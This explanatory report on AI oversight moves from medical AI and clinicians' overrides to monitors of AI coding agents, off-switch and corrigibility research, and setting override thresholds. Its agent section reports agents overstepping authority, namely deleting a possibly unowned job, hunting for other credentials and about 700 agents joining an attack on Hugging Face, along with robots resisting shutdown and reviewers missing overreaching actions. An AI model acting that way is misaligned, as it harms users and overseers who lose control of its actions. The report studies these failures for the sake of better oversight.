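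Warning people about an AI's errors may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 students played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease, and reports that such a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. But the participants who used the failing heart-sound software had read only about its good record.

### Why an uncertain AI can do harm

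An AI's advice can make a doctor less accurate even when the advice is reasonable. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. It varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

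The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When they saw its probability, they moved their estimates towards it, but they became no more accurate on average because the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. The advice also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but it made those who would have been confident that the patient was healthy less accurate.

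A perfectly rational reader couldn't lose accuracy on average from extra information, since she could always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated how radiologists combine the two sources. In simplified form, their best-fitting model is

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (evidence from AI) + 0.88 × (log-odds without AI)

The weight of 0.26 means that radiologists adjusted their assessments only about a quarter as much as the AI's evidence would warrant if it were independent of their own. This underweighting alone would make the advice less useful but never harmful. The harm comes from radiologists also treating the AI's evidence as independent, although both had looked at the same X-ray.

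Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% probability of disease, while the AI estimates 30% from the same shadow. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, it counts in favour of disease because 30% is well above 10%. Even if she gives that evidence a weight of only 0.26 and keeps her own at full weight, her estimate rises from 40% to 49%. But the AI's estimate gives her no new information about the shadow, and if anything its lower figure is a reason to lower hers. In the experiment, radiologists' estimates did rise when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%.

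The clinical history, which the AI never saw, improved the radiologists' accuracy, so they had information that could justify an override, like the doctor who knows about the broken leg. Statistically combining their unaided judgements with the AI's also gave a higher AUROC than the AI alone (0.88 against 0.85), but radiologists who saw the AI's output did not achieve that gain.

Radiologists who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses the same data and finds that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI.

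Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most patients are best served when either the AI or a radiologist working without it makes the decision. Few are best served by a radiologist who sees the AI's output before deciding. The AI was an academic system from 2019, so these proportions would be different with a newer one.

### Letting confidence decide who reads the scan

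Breast screening is a natural place to try this division of labour because most mammograms are normal and many are easy to read. Leibig and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated it on past examinations from Germany. If the AI was confident that a mammogram was normal or showed cancer, its decision stood. It referred the rest to a radiologist.

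On its own, the AI was less accurate than the average radiologist. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, it detected 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the normal examinations. But when the AI decided only the 63% of examinations where it was most confident and the radiologist decided the rest, together they detected 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared one percentage point more of the normal examinations. A less accurate reader can therefore improve the result if its confidence predicts its errors well, which the risk–coverage curves described earlier would show.

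CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and its partners, also takes account of how accurate the clinicians are. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. It identifies the scores at which clinicians have been more accurate than the AI, and refers new cases with those scores to clinicians. This compares q with p, using the AI's score in place of all other information about the patient.

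On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems.

Both results come from replaying old cases, which assumes that radiologists would read the referred scans just as they did before. In practice, they would know that these scans were difficult for the AI, which could change how they read them. The German test set also counted only cancers that screening had found, so the AI got no credit for finding cancers that the original readers had missed.

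### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Software that checks prescriptions is the oldest machine overseer in common use in medicine. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and shows an alert if the order breaks a rule. The doctor can usually dismiss the alert and go ahead with the order.

In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier research and found that doctors dismissed 49–96% of alerts. These rates don't measure how many dismissals were mistakes. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that doctors had dismissed 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these dismissals appropriate.

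The approval rate varied widely by type of alert. The reviewers approved 92% of dismissed allergy alerts but only 12% of dismissed alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. Many allergy alerts concern a drug the patient has already taken safely, whereas a kidney alert is more likely to concern something the doctor has overlooked. To reduce pointless interruptions, a hospital could therefore remove many allergy alerts at little risk, but it should keep the kidney alerts and find out why doctors ignore them.

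Wrongly dismissing a medication alert can do harm. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018), Wong and colleagues judged 81.6% of 2,448 dismissals appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate dismissals, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

We should expect high dismissal rates when errors are rare. In the earlier table, an overseer who is right 90% of the time and checks decisions that are 99% accurate raises 99 false objections for every nine correct ones, so a doctor who dismisses 92% of such alerts may be making no mistakes.

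After 99 false alerts, a clinician may not read the next one, a problem known as alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 primary care clinicians and found that the chance of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. So each weak alert makes clinicians less likely to act on the strong ones.

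### A safety net for missed cancers

This problem should be smaller for an alert that appears rarely and is often right. PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany's breast screening programme, tested such an alert in routine practice (Eisemann et al., 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Radiologists in the study could use an AI that labelled the mammograms it rated as clearly normal. The AI also served as a safety net. If a radiologist read a mammogram as normal but the AI rated it as highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to look again. The radiologist could accept the alert or keep the original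 reading.

| Stage, among 260,739 women screened with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety-net alerts | 3,959 |
| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

The alert appeared in 1.5% of examinations, and radiologists accepted 27% of the alerts. Of the 541 women recalled, 38% had cancer, about twice the share among all the women recalled in the AI group. The other 337 had further tests but did not have cancer. If the cancers count as rescues and the needless recalls as regressions, the safety net was worthwhile as long as missing a cancer is more than 1.7 times as bad as a needless recall, and few people would put the ratio that low.

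There were at most 204 rescues, because the other radiologist might have spotted some of those cancers anyway. The number of cancers among the 2,882 dismissed alerts is also unknown, and counting them would require following those women until any missed cancers appeared.

Radiologists also disagreed with the AI in the other direction, sending 8,032 mammograms it had labelled normal to the consensus conference. The conference recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. If the AI's label had been final, those 20 cancers would have gone undetected at that screening, and 1,885 women would have avoided a needless recall. Letting radiologists overrule the label makes sense only if a missed cancer is at least 94 times as bad as a needless recall. That is a much harder judgement than the one about the safety net, and it leaves out the radiologists' time.

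Overall, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with the AI. PRAIM wasn't randomised because radiologists chose when to use the AI, but the researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups. With the safety net, unlike in the heart-sound experiment, the radiologist judges first and the AI interrupts only if there is strong evidence against her judgement. Judging first may work better when the AI rarely interrupts.

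### The legal risk of disagreeing

McLaughlin and Spiess's model of judges and algorithms includes an extra personal loss for a mistake made against advice. For doctors, part of that loss is the risk of a lawsuit. Bernstein and colleagues measured this risk by having more than 1,300 members of the public act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed.

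| What jurors heard about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist's error is the same in every row, but the share of jurors who ruled against her was 17 points higher when she had overruled a correct AI. In the other case, a missed lung cancer, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. This is sound reasoning, since a doctor has good grounds for dismissing an alarm from an AI that raises many false ones.

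The order of work also matters to jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment with 282 people and the same missed bleed. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

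Hospitals may adopt double reading for legal protection, but that doesn't mean it makes patients safer. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first didn't make doctors any more accurate. A second reading also takes time that many radiologists don't have.

A doctor who dismisses a correct flag may face a jury, whereas one who orders an unnecessary scan because of a false flag probably won't. As with the judges, this lowers the level of patient risk at which she follows the AI. Suppose a missed bleed is 50 times as bad as a needless scan, and she fears a lawsuit as much as the missed bleed. Her threshold for ordering a scan then drops from about a 2% chance of a bleed to about 1%, and every patient whose risk falls between the two gets a scan to protect the doctor. Bernstein warns of this kind of defensive medicine, which adds to costs and to patients' anxiety.

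These are reactions to short written cases, and most real malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. Courts have set few precedents on how AI changes a doctor's liability. For now, the provider who uses an AI tool (the doctor or hospital) remains responsible in most US states if something goes wrong, the head of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner (2026) in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*.

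In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product harms a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be held responsible for harm from tools that doctors are required to use. A law that protected only doctors who followed the AI would make disagreeing with it riskier than it is now. To remove the penalty for a justified override, the law would also have to protect doctors who rejected the AI's advice for good reasons and recorded those reasons at the time.

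## When should a monitor stop an AI agent?

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. A wrong diagnosis does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent acts on its own decisions, so its overseer has to judge actions, often before they take effect. Unlike an answer, an action can also be wrong because nobody authorised it, even if it does exactly what the agent intended.

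Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. A user told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "cancel my job". The agent searched for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have been someone else's. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

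When the overriding rule is applied to an action, p must be the probability that the action is harmless and within the agent's authority. The agent's confidence usually measures the probability that the action will work instead. For example, an agent may be 99% sure that a password it found will open a database, but the overseer can't tell from that whether the agent is allowed to use the password.

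Agreement between agents gives a monitor little reason to let them continue. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

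Many of the 700 agents were copies of one another because OpenAI had launched them on only a few models, so their votes, like repeated samples from one model, gave little independent evidence. Even if all 700 votes had been independent, they would have shown only that the agents thought the attack would help them, and none of the agents had the authority to approve it.

### When a machine gains by accepting correction

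A monitor's job is easier if the agent has no reason to resist it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure of U, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants only what is best for the person.

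If the person knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Say the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once yields 4 on average. Waiting yields 8, because the person blocks the bad case. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting.

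People also make mistakes, and a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Suppose the person in the earlier example makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting at once only if she errs less than a third of the time. If the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if she errs less than 4% of the time. This is the overriding rule applied to the primary system's choice between waiting and acting.

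Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic overseer, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain = σ² × (how strongly the person's choice responds to U) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, so an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. But in the paper's simulations, giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence supports made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

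The result also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this limit themselves, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it among the conditions for deference. A robot that can learn about U elsewhere may prefer to do that first and then decide for itself.

### What obedience costs

A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person who gives the orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, measured what this costs. Their robot receives an order at each step, uses the orders to infer what the person wants, and may then choose a different action. Its autonomy advantage is

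advantage = E[value of the robot's choice − value of the action ordered]

If the robot's model of the person is right, the advantage of autonomy over obedience is never negative, and the best robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a bad one. In simulations, robots eventually gained more from autonomy when the person made more errors, but they took longer to reach that gain because they could learn less from her orders about what she wanted.

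A mistaken model of the owner's aims can turn the advantage into a loss. For example, a delivery robot's model might cover speed and battery use but leave out noise. At night, its owner orders it to take the long route, away from the bedrooms. No weighting of speed and battery use makes that route best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the short one. More such orders won't correct it, because its model can't represent her concern about noise.

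In the simulations, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the blindly obedient robot. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

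Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its model, after learning from a single order, would have chosen the action ordered. With the learning method they used, a sound model should nearly always choose that action. If the model often chooses a different one, the robot keeps obeying. The safeguard improved results for robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others. The researchers advise erring on the side of obedience until models of human aims are better.

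Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows why a stop shouldn't depend on the robot's agreement. In one example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's goals. In half of those cases the robot takes an action that loses 50 units, an average loss of 2.5 units across all cases, while the best possible result in any case is a gain of 2. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should carry on. If the programmers hard-code the shutdown, so that it happens whatever the robot concludes, the person overseeing the robot can achieve an average gain of 0.9. This works only if the robot can't avoid situations in which she can use the shutdown.

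### When the agent knows more than the overseer

In the off-switch game, the person knows whether the action is good, but the overseer of a coding agent often doesn't, because the agent has read files she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting some files. The person knows her operating system's version, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

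| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the overseer should refuse on version 1, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2, where it is worth +2, for an average result of 1. If the agent runs version 1 code without asking and waits only with version 2 code, the average rises to 1.75. So always waiting isn't the best policy, even with a perfectly rational overseer.

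But telling her which code the agent has works better than bypassing her. She can then approve only the matching pairs, which raises the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can leave the decision to the person without loss. A request for approval should therefore include what the agent has found, provided the overseer can rely on the report.

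A request for approval can be informative even when the agent gives no reason for it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Fetching an item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator, who can't see the sensor readings, puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the job looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her. On that estimate she would approve the job even if the robot asked, and because asking carries a penalty, the robot doesn't ask. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer the hazard from the request, and she stops the job. She couldn't infer this if the robot also asked about every routine step.

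### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions while raising false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, the results are:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions, that share would still be about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%.

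Blocking an action makes sense even at a 9% chance of harm if letting a harmful action through is more than 10.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and wiping a company's database is far worse than that. Intervening is harder to justify if the monitor responds to an alarm by ending the whole task and undoing the agent's work, because each false alarm then does much more damage. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions will set off at least one false alarm 87% of the time, so the monitor would undo most long tasks even when the agent had done nothing harmful.

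A pause holds back the action without ending the task while a person or another system checks it. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. About 86 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 63% are now real, which makes ending the task much easier to justify. The second check lets through nine or ten harmful actions that the monitor had caught, but it spares 949 harmless tasks. Leaving aside the delay and effort of the pauses, this is better than ending the task at every alarm unless one harmful action is as bad as 100 wrongly ended tasks. If the harm could be worse than that, the action should stay on hold until a person has decided.

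A pause matters most when nobody can undo the action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command) by its customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 100,000 actions would include 800 irreversible ones, so holding only those for approval would take fewer reviews than the monitor's 1,094 alarms. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the actions and often couldn't see the systems around them. The rule would also miss reversible harm that is expensive to repair.

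### What deployed reviewers catch

Anthropic and OpenAI now use AI reviewers to approve or block their coding agents' actions. Anthropic's reviewer works in two steps. A fast filter, told to err towards blocking, checks each action that existing rules don't allow, and a slower check then reasons about whatever the filter flags. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and has a separate agent review requests to go outside it.

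| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, both steps | 0.4% | 17% |
| Codex | 0.9% | 9.7% |

If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, about 1% of the fast filter's alarms would be real, compared with 17% after the second step. But the second step also increases misses. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, a sample so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

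The Codex figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.9% is the share of requests that the reviewer refused although users had approved them, and some of those refusals may have been right. The harmful actions in that test were synthetic.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve the action. Showing it the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions made it less accurate.

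An independent test on harder cases found far more misses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used tasks that made the user's goal clear but not what the agent was allowed to touch. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Code took 253 actions, of which 142 overstepped, and 115 of those (81.0%) went through. It also blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions. Part of the reason for the misses is that Claude Code lets agents edit files inside the project without review, on the grounds that users can inspect and undo such edits. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% isn't an estimate for everyday work, but it shows how much a reviewer's miss rate depends on clear instructions.

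Some monitors review an agent's actions only afterwards. AI News reports that one at OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 to people as moderately concerning, many of them deliberate tests. As of March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face, it had raised no alert at the highest level, so the lack of such alerts was a poor predictor of what followed. Such a monitor also can't prevent an irreversible action.

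### How closely people watch

Before these reviewers were introduced, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each command that could change something. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if 1 action in 1,000 were harmful.

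An experiment described on the same page provides better evidence. During a coding study, Anthropic replaced one approval request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have caught less than one percentage point more than the reviewer alone.

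The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and the experiment didn't compare false alarms. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the AI reviewer than it did under the old default. Still, the gap is too large for these reservations to explain easily.

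People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, although some of these rejections are surely about taste. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person is in a better position to judge a few important requests a day than hundreds of trivial ones.

Experienced users have moved in this direction on their own. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had gone from being a gate to being a switch. But few of the interruptions were emergency stops. Users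 most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow or excessive.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. This is some evidence that its questions carry information, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether it stopped at the right moments.

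### What happens after a block

In both products, a blocked agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex. Under the old rules, Codex would have stopped to ask the user 720 times. Instead, the reviewer checked those 720 actions and refused seven. Codex found another route in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

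Repeated blocks are stronger evidence that something is wrong, and both companies escalate in response. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the process if no user is present. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but an agent that retries a similar command may be wrongly blocked for the same reason each time.

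A fixed limit of 20 blocks will eventually interrupt any session that runs long enough, even if the agent does nothing wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, this happens after about 5,000 actions. A limit of ten refusals in 50 reviews would practically never be reached by chance, however long the session.

Codex also distinguishes a review that times out from a refusal, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show the action is unsafe. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, which corrects a false alarm without authorising similar actions later.

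## How should an override threshold be set?

An organisation can set an override threshold by counting how past disagreements between the primary and the overseer turned out. Calculating when an override improves the outcome requires the probability that each party is right, which hardly anyone knows in advance. The organisation can instead use a record of rescues, where an override corrected an error, and regressions, where it introduced one.

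### Counting disagreements by confidence band

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the two errors, leaving a wrong decision in place and spoiling a right one, and agree how many times worse one is than the other.
2. Let the primary's decisions stand for a trial period. The overseer records every change she would have made, and someone then establishes the right answer in those cases.
3. Sort the disagreements into bands by the primary's confidence, and count the rescues and regressions in each band.
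4. Override in each band where the rescues prevent more harm than the regressions cause.
5. Check that the reviewers have time for all the cases in those bands.

Only the disagreements need labels, because an overseer who agrees with the primary changes nothing. Take 10,000 cases with 600 disagreements, 200 in each of three bands:

| Primary's confidence | Rescues | Regressions | Both wrong | Change in accuracy (points) | Overriding pays if a missed error is worse than a regression by a factor of more than |
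|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 130 | 50 | 20 | +0.8 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 80 | 100 | 20 | −0.2 | 1.25 |
| High | 30 | 160 | 10 | −1.3 | 5.3 |

If both errors are equally bad, the overseer should override only in the low band, which raises accuracy by 0.8 points. Overriding in all three bands would lower it by 0.7 points.

If a missed error is five times as bad as a regression, overriding is worthwhile in the middle band too, because 80 rescues prevent 400 units of harm and 100 regressions cause 100. In the high band, 30 rescues prevent 150 units and 160 regressions cause 160, so the overseer should still leave those decisions alone. Overriding in the high band becomes worthwhile only when a missed error is more than 5.3 times as bad as a regression.

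These limits are rough because each band has only 200 disagreements. Sampling error alone means the true limit for the high band could be anywhere from about 3.6 to 7.9, so an organisation with a cost ratio of five can't be sure whether it is above or below the limit. But the choice of whether to override in that band matters least when the ratio is close to the limit. At a ratio of five, overriding in the low and middle bands prevents a net 900 units of harm, and adding the high band reduces that only to 890.

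An organisation may also want to limit regressions whatever the cost ratio. The Minority Sentinel rule for lone dissenters, for example, limited how many correct decisions could be overturned. If the organisation allows regressions in at most 1% of cases, the overseer can override in the low band, which would cause 50 regressions, but not in both the low and middle bands, which would cause 150.

A threshold chosen because it did well on past cases will usually do a little worse on new ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where it passed only if they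 could be 95% confident that it met the accuracy target. Only 46% of thresholds passed when they were chosen to just meet the target on the first half, compared with 95% when the researchers aimed five points above it.

### Different thresholds for different answers

One table of counts is enough only if an error does the same harm whichever answer the primary gave. Otherwise, each answer needs its own table and threshold. In the river example from Yu and colleagues, the thresholds were 1% for predictions of safe water and 33% for predictions of warm water, assuming a perfect reviewer.

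An imperfect reviewer changes both thresholds. Let a be the reviewer's accuracy and p the probability that the water is warm. At the same costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, the expected cost of a review is

1 + (1 − a) × [100p + 3(1 − p)]

For a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold for safe predictions rises only from 1% to 1.4%. But she should never review a prediction of warm water. Even when the model assigns the two outcomes equal probability, the expected loss is 1.5 if the prediction stands and 6.15 if she reviews it, because some of her mistakes would turn a correct warning into a missed warm day. By this formula, reviewing warm predictions is worthwhile only if the reviewer is more than 99% accurate. An organisation that used one threshold for both predictions would therefore send her cases where her review increases the expected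 loss.

### Reviewer capacity

A reviewer has to examine every case in a band to find the ones where she disagrees. Suppose the low band in the example contains 1,000 cases and the middle band 3,000. At a cost ratio of five, reviewing the low band prevents a net 600 units of harm, or 0.6 per review. Reviewing the middle band prevents a net 300, or 0.1 per review. If there is time for 2,000 reviews, the low band should come first, which leaves enough time for a third of the middle band. If the burden of each review outweighs 0.1 units of harm, the middle band isn't worth reviewing.

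Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, the best way to use a limited number of reviews is to check cases in order of expected saving, from highest to lowest. Each review then saves no more than the one before it. This order can differ sharply from a ranking by risk of error. With a perfect reviewer, checking a safe prediction that has a 5% risk of error saves 100 × 0.05 − 1 = 4 units, while checking a warm prediction with a 45% risk saves only 3 × 0.45 − 1 = 0.35.

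The capacity an organisation needs also depends on how well the primary's confidence predicts its errors. In the study of patients' records, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, so there were few possible thresholds, and the only one that met the target with the margin sent every case to review.

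No reviewer checked these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time on whatever they received, although the cases an AI is unsure about may be hard for people too. Under that assumption, the pair can't exceed 90% accuracy unless the AI does. With a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review, partly because the five-point margin raised the effective target to 90%. Reviewers may also get worse as they review more. In Anthropic's coding experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had seen.

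### Two thresholds and graded responses

With a single threshold, the overseer can only leave a decision alone or override it. Adding a second threshold, as in Chow's rule, lets her send the doubtful cases in between for review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies this scheme with a perfect reviewer. If the aim is accuracy, reviewing a case with probability p is worth the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the best cases to review are those closest to 50%.

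The best threshold depends on what it is meant to maximise. Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases under 900 pairs of thresholds and scored each pair mainly by how many true positives the system found. They report that the upper threshold had little effect on this score, which they attribute to most probabilities lying near 0 or 1. But by their own formula, the upper threshold can't affect the score, because a true positive counts the same whether the software or the reviewer accepts it. Accepting every case without review would give the highest score. They note that an organisation could instead count all correct decisions. An override threshold needs a score of that kind, which accounts for regressions.

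The costs determine how wide the review band should be. Let w be the probability that the primary's yes-or-no decision is wrong, L the harm from leaving an error in place, S the harm from spoiling a right decision and c the cost of asking a reviewer who is always right. The expected costs are

- w × L for leaving the decision alone
- (1 − w) × S for overriding it
- c for a review

With L = 5, S = 1 and c = 0.2, the overseer should leave the decision alone when w is below 4%, override it when w is above 80%, and ask for a review in between. Without a reviewer, she would override whenever w is above 17%. The range of w that calls for a review narrows as c, the loss from reviewing, increases, and it disappears once c reaches 0.83.

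Asking for a review is one of several responses that are milder than replacing a decision:

| Response | What happens to the decision | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | It stands unless the primary changes it | The evidence is weak and the primary may be able to explain |
| Pause | It waits | More evidence is coming and a delay does little harm |
| Veto | It doesn't take effect, and nothing replaces it | The decision is probably wrong, but the right one is unknown |
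| Replace | The overseer's decision takes effect | The overseer's decision is better than both the primary's and no decision |

When there are more than two options, an overseer needs different evidence to veto the primary system's answer than to replace it. Suppose a doctor thinks an AI's diagnosis has a 20% chance of being right and her own best alternative has a 35% chance. She has good reason to block treatment for the condition the AI diagnosed. But her own diagnosis has a 65% chance of being wrong, so if the patient can wait, ordering more tests is better than acting on it.

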